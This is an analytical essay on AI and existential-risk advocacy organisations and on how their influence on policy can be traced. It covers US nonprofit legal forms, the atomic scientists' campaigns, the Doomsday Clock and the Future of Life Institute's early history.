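# Advocacy organisations on AI and existential risk, and their influence on policy

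## What advocacy organisations do and how influence can be traced

Advocacy organisations on existential risk are nonprofits that try to change public opinion, law or company conduct to prevent powerful technologies from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb began this kind of campaigning in 1945. Newer organisations, most founded since 2013, work mainly on artificial intelligence. Some also do research, but the term excludes institutes that publish research without asking anything of legislators, companies or the public.

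An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects, so an unending worldwide tyranny would count even if everyone survived it. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, so the label shifts to newer models as they surpass older ones. A bill on frontier models places duties on companies for systems they already build. A ban on superintelligence is harder to draft because it has to define something that no company has yet made.

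### The organisations

In their own accounts, among them the Future of Life Institute's *Our mission*, ControlAI's *About Us*, PauseAI's *About Us* and Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, the main organisations describe themselves roughly as follows:

- The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists began as a scientists' newsletter after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and now publishes online about man-made threats to human existence.
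- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), established in 2014, tries to steer AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology away from large-scale harm, partly by linking experts with policymakers.
- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco does safety research, trains researchers and argues for safety standards.
- Encode, a small American group that Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager, works on state and federal AI bills.
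- ControlAI briefs lawmakers, chiefly in Britain and North America, on the risk of extinction from superintelligence.
- PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht in May 2023, organises volunteers and protests for a halt to frontier AI development until someone can prove it safe.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, set out in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, soon turned to the problem of making such AI safe, and now wants all AI development to stop until researchers have solved it.
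- Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 300 groups in over 70 countries that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action.

Some of these groups are connected. Encode, for instance, names FLI among its funders, so their support for the same bill is not fully independent.

### Legal forms

Several of the American groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return Congress restricts the charities' political activity. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that these charities may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, and that lobbying may not make up a substantial part of their work. The National Law Review's *Religious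 Organizations and Political Activity* (2026) confirmed that the ban on endorsements still applied to the election of November 2026.

The tax definition of lobbying is narrower than the everyday one. It covers attempts to influence legislation, whether a charity contacts legislators itself or urges the public to do so. Nonpartisan research generally does not count, nor does testimony that a legislature has officially requested, nor contact with government agencies about matters other than legislation. Much of what an expert organisation does in a capital city is therefore not lobbying under this definition.

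How much lobbying is "substantial" depends on which of two tests a charity chooses. It can elect a numerical limit of 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of everything above that, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $5 million a year can therefore spend $400,000 on lobbying, including at most $100,000 on appeals to the public. It pays a 25% tax on any excess, and loses its exemption if it normally spends more than one and a half times either limit. Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities choose this test. The others face a vaguer standard, under which courts weigh how important lobbying is to the organisation and how much time it takes. Charities can still have frequent contact with legislators under these rules. PauseAI US, a 501(c)(3), reports 194 meetings with lawmakers.

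A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit for its cause and may also do election work, as long as that is not its primary activity. There is no fixed threshold for "primary". The tax authority proposed clearer rules in 2013 but dropped them after a record number of public comments, and Congress has since given it no money to write new ones. According to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations*, groups that interpret the rule aggressively treat 49% of spending as the limit for election work. The drawback of 501(c)(4) status is that donors generally cannot deduct their gifts.

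Super PACs exist only to influence elections. They date from 2010, when two court rulings allowed unlimited election spending by groups independent of the candidates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, a super PAC may raise and spend any amount to elect or defeat federal candidates, but it may not give them money or coordinate its spending with them. That separation has weakened, because the Federal Election Commission now lets candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid canvassing. The Campaign Legal Center, a reform group, lists this change among the commission's most damaging decisions in its report *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025).

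One campaign often runs several of these bodies because each can do something the others cannot. The Supreme Court described this arrangement in a 1983 case about a group that was denied charitable status because it planned to lobby heavily. The court held that Congress had declined to subsidise the group's lobbying without silencing it. The group could lobby through a 501(c)(4) and collect deductible gifts for its other work through a separate charity. CAIS has this structure, with the center itself as the charity and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the 501(c)(4). ControlAI pairs a British nonprofit company with an American 501(c)(4).

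The forms also differ in what outsiders can learn about donors. A super PAC must name its contributors in public filings, but if a contributor is another organisation, the people behind it may stay hidden. Public charities report large donors to the tax authority, which removes the names before publication. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has not had to include those names in its return. Unless a group chooses to publish its funders, the public may therefore be unable to find out who paid for a campaign.

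### Tactics

An open letter is a public text that makes a demand or gives a warning, and its influence depends on the number and standing of its signers. It is easy to organise and gives journalists a story, but officials may discount it because signing takes little effort.

Giving expert advice takes more work. It includes briefing legislators, testifying at hearings and replying to official consultations. ControlAI's British campaign consists largely of one-to-one briefings that each end with a request to sign a statement in favour of binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, nearly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Some groups go further and sponsor a bill. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that backs a bill from the start, often helps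 to draft it, and gathers support for it, while a legislator takes it through the chamber. Encode was a formal sponsor of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI.

Other tactics work through publicity. Organisations advertise to voters or to the few officials who matter for a decision. They publish scorecards that grade AI developers on their safety practices, hoping that a bad grade will embarrass a company or worry its customers. Some protest outside companies' offices. PauseAI held its first protest at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and in June 2025 it gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office to accuse the company of breaking its safety commitments. Organisations also spend money on elections to reward or punish politicians directly, and in the United States they usually do this through super PACs.

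### Stages of influence

A campaign can succeed at drawing notice and change nothing else. Five stages separate the possible results:

1. Attention: journalists, the public or individual politicians take up the subject.
2. Agenda: a parliament, ministry or international body puts it down for formal discussion.
3. Wording: the campaign's ideas or phrases enter an official text, such as a bill or a resolution.
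4. Binding decision: a government or legislature adopts a rule that others must obey.
5. Enforcement: someone checks compliance and acts on violations.

The Big Ask, a British climate campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005, got most of the way along the scale above. Some 200,000 people wrote to their members of parliament, and 412 MPs signed a motion. A climate bill entered the government's programme 18 months after the launch and became law in November 2008. By May 2026, ControlAI had collected the signatures of 125 British parliamentarians, and the House of Lords had held two debates. Fortune (2026) put the number of signatures at more than 125 in July. In March, a group of MPs had proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but by May the Commons had not considered it. On the same scale, ControlAI's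 campaign had reached proposed wording but no binding decision.

Campaigns to block legislation are hard to place on the scale. Encode lists the defeat in Congress of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws among its successes. If that claim is right, the campaign affected a binding decision, but the decision produced no text in which its influence could be traced.

### How to infer influence

The easiest evidence of influence to find is that a policy step followed a campaign. Campaigners launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in early 2013, and late that year the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to take up the subject. But a campaign and a government may both be responding to something else. MIRI credits the success of ChatGPT with a much wider discussion of extinction risk in 2023, and it shifted much of its own work to public communication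 that year, but legislators had seen ChatGPT too. Official events can also prompt campaigning, since activists pick dates when officials are already meeting. PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries ahead of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the summit would have taken place without them.

Shared wording is better evidence of influence, especially when the drafting history is known. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, drafted the shutdown amendment with the group's input. Without such a history, a shared phrase proves little. The statement that ControlAI asks politicians to sign repeats the idea that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", a phrase from a 2023 CAIS statement. A minister who used it could have picked it up from either group or from a newspaper. Officials can also use a campaign's wording but leave out the obligation attached to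 it.

The people who made a decision know things about it that no document records, so their testimony can settle questions that dates and drafts leave open. But they also have reasons to slant their accounts. A legislator may credit scientists or bereaved parents because that makes a law look well founded, or leave out a lobby group because its help is awkward to admit. Recognition at a ceremony is even weaker evidence of influence than testimony. Encode notes that its staff appeared with Governor J. B. Pritzker when he signed the Illinois AI safety law. This is good evidence that they were on friendly terms, but only weak evidence that the law depended on Encode's help.

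Campaigners' own accounts deserve even more suspicion, because donors read them. ControlAI claims in its *2025 Impact report* that it "sparked" the two debates in the House of Lords, and it may have. But campaigners are often unsure what works. In an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Revanur said that her side often puts resources into efforts and learns only afterwards that they failed. Her rule for dealing with this uncertainty was "If you do everything, you will win." A group that follows this rule will find it hard to tell later which of its efforts mattered.

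Assessing a campaign's influence requires estimating what would have happened without it. No one can observe this, so the usual substitute is a comparison with similar campaigns. lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's parliamentary work with eight other British campaigns and judged it to be the fastest or close to it. ControlAI had gathered 125 signatories in 16 months with about three staff. That is roughly 94 a year, compared with about 45 a year for the climate campaign Zero Hour.

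The ranking depends on whether all signatories are counted or only MPs. Of ControlAI's 125 signatories, 32 sat in devolved legislatures and about half of the other 93 sat in the unelected House of Lords, which leaves fewer than 50 MPs. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, so it recruited MPs more than twice as fast. But it had a sympathetic press and a cause that 61% of the public already supported, whereas ControlAI began with no contacts in parliament and an unfamiliar subject.

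The authors also disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI could comment on their draft. They also measured signatures rather than policy, which is a more important limitation for tracing influence. A campaign may gather many signatures and still have little influence on policy. By the authors' own figures, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

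### Epistemic communities

Political scientists use the concept of an epistemic community to explain why officials might listen to campaigning scientists. An epistemic community is a network of experts with recognised knowledge relevant to policy, who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Officials turn to such networks when they face a technical problem they do not understand. The standard example is the group of nuclear scientists and strategists whose ideas shaped the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

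Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the concept to AI researchers and the campaigners around them, using cases from 2013 to 2019. Following the political scientist Mai'a Cross, Belfield looked for five conditions under which experts tend to persuade:

- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
- the experts have access to decision-makers and understand them;
- respected data exist, and the experts' goals fit the norms of the institutions they address;
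- they step in early, or while the matter is still a technical one;
- they are credible, and more united than their opponents.

Belfield found that the AI community met all five to a fair degree. It had put autonomous weapons on the international agenda, and its experts had written ethics guidelines on which the European Commission planned to base regulation. It had not won a ban on autonomous weapons, perhaps partly because armies had not yet used them and so nobody could measure their humanitarian harm.

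Advocates could also influence decisions without persuading the people who made them. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the US Defense Department, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes this kind of success to bargaining power. Skilled AI researchers were scarce and costly to replace, so managers had reason to take their threat to leave seriously whether or not they found the researchers' arguments convincing. A larger supply of researchers would weaken that threat.

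The study is limited as a test of what makes activism succeed. Belfield worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, part of the community the study examines, and chose cases to illustrate activism, mostly ones where it had achieved something. The five conditions that successful campaigns meet might therefore be just as common in failed ones. The study's forecast is more useful. Belfield expected experts to keep their access while the subject became less new and more partisan, but doubted that they would stay united.

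The doubt about unity was justified. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until the safety problem is solved, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund promotes policies to "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and guard against threats to national security. Experts who disagree this much no longer share the policy aim that the definition requires. Laws have still passed, with help from alliances that extend beyond experts. Encode's coalition includes socially conservative family groups, grieving mothers and Hollywood actors alongside AI safety researchers. Legislators' reasons for listening to parents and actors have little to do with technical uncertainty.

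## The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the Doomsday Clock

The first experts to lobby a government about a technology that might end civilisation came from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. They wrote a secret report in June 1945, which officials rejected, but went on to help shape a federal law enacted in August 1946. They also founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which since 1947 has expressed its view of the danger as the time on a clock.

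### The Franck Report

In early June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago met to consider what would follow if the United States used one. The physicist James Franck chaired the committee, and the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch did most of the writing. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) told the War Department in *The Franck Report* that an American monopoly would not last. The basic physics was common knowledge, so secrecy would protect the country for a few years at most. The United States could not control all the world's uranium either, since the Soviet Union very probably had deposits of its own. Even a larger stockpile would give little safety, because a rival that feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first and could hide bombs in American cities in advance.

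The remaining option was an international agreement, which would require trust. The committee thought that bombing Japan without warning might destroy that trust, so it proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. It did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. The committee also argued that, even if an arms race was inevitable, the first use of the bomb would start it, so the United States would gain by waiting until it had a substantial stockpile.

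The committee's forecast was good. It expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The government did not follow the committee's recommendation. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to present it to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, one of Stimson's aides misled Franck. The government's panel of scientists considered a demonstration and, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, concluded that it would not convince Japan to surrender.

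### The fight over the Atomic Energy Act

After Hiroshima the War Department asked the scientists to be discreet. They complied for two months, then spoke out publicly in October 1945, when the department's plan for atomic energy reached Congress as the May-Johnson bill. The bill would have created a commission with sole custody of atomic materials, plants and technical information, and military officers could have held its two most powerful posts. Sharing atomic information without permission would have carried a prison sentence of up to five years, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, or up to ten, according to the science writer Daniel Garisto.

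Representative Andrew May, one of the bill's two sponsors, allowed a single day of public hearings, on 9 October. The witnesses were mostly close to the War Department, and one was General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. The army had accidentally helped the bill's opponents by gathering scientists into a few large laboratories that were used to working together. These laboratories now coordinated by telegram and telephone. By the end of October, people from every major laboratory had founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists in Washington, with a small office and one secretary. The laboratories agreed to send representatives to meet senators three times a week.

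They argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that strict secrecy would damage research, and that only international control could deal with the weapons. Unions, farmers and women's organisations backed them. Under this pressure, May held a second day of hearings on 18 October, where Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, testified.

The scientists were divided. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supported the bill, and many of his former staff were loyal to him. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, notes that the scientists who already advised the government, including Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, stayed out of the movement. Of the 23 delegates at the federation's Washington office that November, only six were 35 or older. The campaign succeeded without the unity that Belfield lists among the conditions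 for experts to persuade.

President Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill by the end of November. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement, after the physicist Edward Condon spent weeks teaching a Senate committee about atomic energy. Truman signed the amended bill as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Five civilian commissioners took over the production of nuclear material and weapons from the army at the start of 1947.

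There is good evidence that the scientists influenced this outcome. They had access to the decision-makers, one of them advised the committee that wrote the new bill, and its text reflected their objections. A presidential adviser, John W. Snyder, also told Truman that the May-Johnson bill neglected peaceful research, which was one of the scientists' complaints. But the May-Johnson bill had other weaknesses. Its drafters had not cleared it with the Bureau of the Budget, and opponents also resented May's attempt to rush it through.

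The scientists' victory on civilian control was also incomplete. The Senate added a committee through which the armed forces could advise the commission, and the president could order the commission to hand over weapons. The scientists did worse on secrecy. A spy scandal in February 1946 hardened opinion in Congress, and the final Act barred the government from sharing weapons information even with Britain, its wartime partner.

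The scientists' most important goal was international control of atomic energy, but they did not achieve it. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which a group including Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department, proposed that an international agency carry out the dangerous activities and leave other research free. The American delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, presented a stricter version, with penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the talks deadlocked. The scientists had persuaded many Americans, but Drueding observes that support at home did not change the views of foreign leaders.

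### A magazine and its sister groups

Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith published the first issue of the Bulletin, a six-page mimeographed newsletter, on 10 December 1945, during the fight over the bill. Yoe (2005) reports in *Nuclear force* that the University of Chicago's chancellor, Robert Hutchins, gave $10,000 towards it. The Bulletin had 500 subscribers at first and nearly 5,000 within two years.

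The Bulletin has added more famous names to its account of its founding over time. The Clock statement from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) attributes the founding to University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the bomb. The 2026 statement adds Albert Einstein and Oppenheimer as founders. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017) instead names Rabinowitch, Goldsmith and John Simpson, a physicist who became the first chairman. Oppenheimer is an especially odd choice because he had supported the bill that the scientists around the Bulletin were trying to stop.

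The movement gradually divided its work among separate bodies, much as AI campaigners do now. In *Kennette Benedict's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016), Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 to 2015, described the magazine as the place for ideas and public debate. The Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, supplied policy analysis to Congress. In 1962 Szilard founded the Council for a Livable World to help elect sympathetic senators, because treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

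By 1950 the original campaign was mostly over. Money had run short, and many scientists wanted to return to their laboratories. Others had become targets of anti-communist investigations. Condon had to defend himself before the House Committee on Un-American Activities. It never proved anything against him, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career.

### Pugwash, Pauling and the test ban

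Hydrogen bombs brought scientists back into politics. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over a Japanese fishing boat and made its crew ill. The philosopher Bertrand Russell then drafted a warning that a war with such weapons might end the human race. Einstein signed it days before he died in April 1955, and Russell published it in London that July with eleven names, nearly all past or future Nobel laureates. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and invited scientists to meet and assess the danger. Its signers did not think a ban on nuclear weapons would be enough, because countries at war would build them again.

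The meeting took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it, and 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War attended. Rabinowitch and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project before the bomb was finished, were among the main organisers of the conferences that followed. These conferences gave the scientists a way to reach people who advised the Soviet government, which they had lacked in 1946. Meeting in private helped them discuss technical problems more frankly, but it also makes the conferences' influence hard to trace.

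The chemist Linus Pauling, another signer of the manifesto, preferred publicity. In 1957 he began collecting scientists' signatures for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, arguing that fallout damaged the health of people everywhere and of future generations. In January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the United Nations a petition with more than 9,000 names from over 40 countries. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, replied that the harm from fallout was negligible and that the United States needed the tests.

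In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. These tests had caused most of the fallout. The preamble lists ending radioactive contamination of the environment as one of the treaty's aims, and this had been the theme of Pauling's petition. The scientists can therefore fairly claim to have influenced what governments wanted from an agreement, though they share the credit with parents' groups and the governments of countries exposed to the fallout.

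They have a weaker claim to have produced the treaty itself. The three governments had been negotiating since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave Washington and Moscow a strong reason to finish. Pugwash's most specific contribution was a 1962 proposal by American and Soviet participants to use sealed automatic seismic stations to detect underground explosions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea, but the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the treaty left underground testing legal. Both countries conducted more tests after 1963 than before. France and China did not sign, and both tested weapons in the atmosphere in the following years.

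The Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded Pauling the Peace Prize on the day the treaty came into force. The timing links the petition to the treaty in public memory, but the prize is not evidence that the petition led to the treaty.

### How the Clock works

The Doomsday Clock started as a cover design. In 1947 the Bulletin's editors wanted to turn their newsletter into a magazine and asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project physicist, for a cover. Langsdorf considered the chemical symbol for uranium but settled on the last quarter of a clock face, to convey how urgent the scientists thought the problem was. The hands stood at seven minutes to midnight because that looked good on the page. Midnight originally represented nuclear catastrophe and now represents any human-made global catastrophe.

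Rabinowitch, as editor, set the Clock after talking to scientists and officials in many countries, and explained each change in the magazine. After he died in 1973, the Bulletin's board took over. A vote in 2008 split that board in two, and one of the two new boards, the Science and Security Board, has set the Clock since then. Its members are experts on nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies. According to CNN (2018), they meet in June and November and announce the result in January. They consult a separate Board of Sponsors, which included eight Nobel laureates in 2026. They may decide to leave the hands where they are. They do not use a formula to set the time. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained that nobody feeds data into a computer to get a number.

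The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* gives a reason for each of the 27 changes since 1947. The main settings are these:

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | None; the artist's choice |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
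| 1984 | 3 minutes | Near-collapse of US-Soviet dialogue |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test; climate change considered for the first time |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | Climate change and new nuclear weapons programmes |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear and climate risk, misuse of information technology |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate risk, online information warfare |
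| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry and the collapse of cooperation |

### Money, climate change and readers

The Bulletin has rarely been financially secure, and periods of lower tension did not help. In 1964, a year after the Bulletin moved the Clock back to twelve minutes to midnight in response to the test ban, the New York Times reported that the magazine might fold, according to Associations Now (2018). Circulation peaked at 25,000 in 1987 and fell to about 10,000 paid copies by 2005. By 2003, sales brought in only a quarter of revenue, and foundation grants almost 53%.

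Benedict arrived in October 2005 from the MacArthur Foundation, a large Chicago grant-maker where she had recommended grants to the Bulletin. She told Mecklin (2025), in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, that she was soon about $30,000 short of what she needed to pay the staff the following month. A former colleague put up $3,000 and told her to ask ten friends for the same amount, and within a week she had the money. Larger grants followed from MacArthur, the Carnegie Corporation, the Lounsbery Foundation and NATO, and the University of Chicago provided free offices. The Bulletin saved money by giving up its print edition. Several editors who were committed to print left, and for about three weeks it had no editor.

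Benedict saw the Clock as the Bulletin's best asset. The Bulletin did not hold a press conference for a change of setting until 1998, when it used MacArthur's money to do so after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. On 17 January 2007 it held a much larger event, in Washington and at the Royal Society in London, with the physicist Stephen Hawking taking part. It presented a redesigned Clock, moved the hand from seven minutes to five minutes to midnight, and for the first time counted climate change among the dangers. CNN carried the announcement live.

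Some board members and the Chicago Tribune objected that the change would dilute the Bulletin's message. Benedict answered that the founders had always written about dangerous technology in general. Rabinowitch had indeed called the bomb only the first of many "dangerous presents from Pandora's box of modern science", and the magazine ran a cover story on global warming in 1978. This history shows that the subject belonged in the magazine, but it doesn't settle whether it belonged on the Clock, where a single hand represents every danger. In 2010, the board moved the hand back by a minute, partly because of talks on nuclear arms and partly because of a climate conference in Copenhagen that many campaigners considered a failure. Readers who saw only the new time could not have known which danger had receded. The Tribune's editorial *Tick, tick goes the Doomsday Clock* (2026) nevertheless treated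 the coming announcement as a serious warning about nuclear war.

The relaunch and the move online brought in many more readers. Mecklin, the editor-in-chief, puts the website's audience at roughly 600,000 a month, 15 or 20 times what it was when he joined in 2011. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Annual Report* gives a lower figure of over 500,000. About half of readers are outside the United States, and nearly half are under 35. Wars attract readers, and the most-read article of 2025, on an Iranian enrichment plant that the United States was about to bomb, had about 430,000 views.

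The Bulletin's revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3.5 million. Donors gave 34% of this and foundations 19%, while 23% came as donated goods and services and the magazine earned 8%. The Bulletin therefore depends less on foundations than it did in 2003, but a single grant can still pay for a whole area of coverage, as the Future of Life Institute's does for reporting on AI.

### Artificial intelligence in the Clock statements

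The Bulletin published articles on AI well before AI became prominent in the Clock statements. When Mecklin arrived in 2011, the magazine covered nuclear weapons, climate change and biosecurity. Biosecurity later grew into a broader category called disruptive technologies. Mecklin, who had followed AI research since about 2006, used the change to commission articles on AI. The early ones dealt with ethics and made the Bulletin a natural outlet for people who feared that a superintelligence might kill or subjugate humanity.

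By 2018 the annual statement covered emerging technologies as well as nuclear weapons and climate change. Lifehacker Australia's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018) joked about "Terminators" when paraphrasing that year's requests, which suggests that at least one concerned autonomous weapons. But none of the short explanations for clock changes in the Bulletin's timeline up to 2026 mentions AI by name, though those for 2018 and 2020 partly cite the misuse of information technology.

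The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' full statement of January 2026, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, covers AI in more detail. In it, the board asks countries to cooperate, through international agreements and national regulation, on measures to reduce the risk of anyone using AI to create biological threats. It also asks the United States, Russia and China to hold talks on guidelines for AI in their armed forces, especially in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

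The statement's longer section, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), explains the second request. The head of US Strategic Command had promised that a human would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but had also said that AI might become part of the systems that advise that human. The board worries that a person who relies heavily on advice from a system nobody can inspect may remain in charge only formally. It also expects AI-generated falsehoods to make it harder for societies to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and it criticises the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety.

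These requests are modest compared with those of the newer AI organisations, as the board does not ask for a pause in AI development or for limits on superintelligence. It treats AI mainly as something that worsens older dangers, which fits its members' expertise and lets it address governments in the familiar language of arms control. For the same reason, people who mainly fear losing control of AI will find little in the statement to campaign for.

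### Objections to the Clock

Critics have long complained that the Clock looks like a measurement but is not one. In *The Trouble with Doomsday* (2017), Michael Rühle objected that it is not an accurate scientific forecast. Benedict did not claim that it was, and in Transcend's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015) she compared the board's work to a doctor's diagnosis, because its members look at data such as warhead numbers and carbon dioxide levels, consider factors that are harder to quantify, and reach a judgement.

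The comparison with a doctor's diagnosis is only partly convincing. A diagnosis can turn out to be wrong, but the board attaches no probability or date to its settings, so no event short of catastrophe could count against them. Comparisons over time are also doubtful. The Clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953 and 85 seconds in 2026, but between those dates the Bulletin changed who set it, added climate change and other threats, and began to count in seconds. When the board moved the hand by one second in 2025, it explained that even a move that small should be taken as a sign of extreme danger. That makes sense as a message, but it doesn't define how much danger a second represents.

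Critics of the Clock most often cite the Cuban missile crisis. ClearanceJobs pointed out that the Clock did not move during the crisis, which was probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war. Benedict replied that the crisis was short and that too little was known at the time about how it would end. This is reasonable, but it means that the Clock, though it can register slow trends, is of little use in an emergency, when a warning would matter most.

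Critics also accuse the Bulletin of political bias. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* repeats a complaint from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the hand stayed still in 2016, under President Obama, when North Korea tested two nuclear devices. Benedict had answered such complaints in 2015 by saying that the Bulletin moved the hand as often under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones, and away from midnight almost as often as towards it. The record supports the first half of that answer better than the second. By then the hand had moved away from midnight eight times, six of them under Republican presidents, and towards it thirteen times. All six moves since have been towards midnight. The wording of recent statements gives critics stronger grounds for complaint than the clock's settings do. In 2026 the board asked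 Congress to repudiate "President Trump's war on renewable energy", a phrase that is unlikely to persuade Republican senators.

Other critics accept the warning but doubt that it helps. When the board set the clock to 90 seconds to midnight in 2023, the New Statesman (2023) argued that so short a time makes people think it is too late to act and frightens some of them for no purpose. The clock's design makes this problem worse, because after decades of movement towards midnight the hand has little room left, and the board has to signal each further deterioration with a smaller step.

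Benedict argues that people may mock the Clock but they pay attention to it. The figures support this. According to the University of Chicago, more than 2,000 media outlets covered the 2015 announcement, and the Bulletin reports that each new setting brings it newsletter subscribers and followers. Advocacy groups also use the announcement in their own emails and articles. But the New Statesman never denied that the Clock gets attention, and neither side offers evidence about what people do after they hear the Clock's new setting.

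Benedict also claimed that the world has avoided nuclear war because leaders have so far heeded warnings, but she did not name a leader who acted because of the Clock. In the best-known changes to the Clock, in 1963 and 1991, the Bulletin moved the hand back after governments had signed treaties.

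## The Future of Life Institute: founding, principles and money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, about 13 times the Bulletin's revenue for that year. Nearly all of its money traces back to one gift of cryptocurrency in 2021. Before the gift, it was a small group that held conferences, published open letters and distributed other donors' money to researchers.

### Volunteers, a conference and $10 million

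EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists five founders. Max Tegmark was a physicist at MIT, and Anthony Aguirre was a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Skype, Viktoriya Krakovna was an AI safety researcher, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, Tegmark's wife, was a psychologist. Volunteers did the work at first, and the institute credits Krakovna with coordinating them. Its tax returns, which ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* summarises, show income of $201,329 and spending of $22,410 in 2014, and no salaries before 2021.

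FLI held its first important conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, the participants included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had just published a book on superintelligence. They produced an open letter calling for research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial as well as more capable. It contained no requests to governments, so researchers could sign it without supporting regulation or accepting any particular view of extinction risk.

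Musk then gave $10 million for research on AI safety. FLI invited applications on 22 January, and on 1 July it announced $7 million in grants to 37 projects at institutions including Berkeley, Oxford and MIT. Some projects were technical, such as work on systems that learn to score well without doing the task their designers intended, and others dealt with policy. The money does not seem to have reached FLI's own accounts all at once, because its tax returns show revenue of only $2.1 million in 2015 and $12.8 million from all donors over the five years to 2019. FLI's other early supporters included the grant-makers Open Philanthropy, which gave $1.9 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $500,000.

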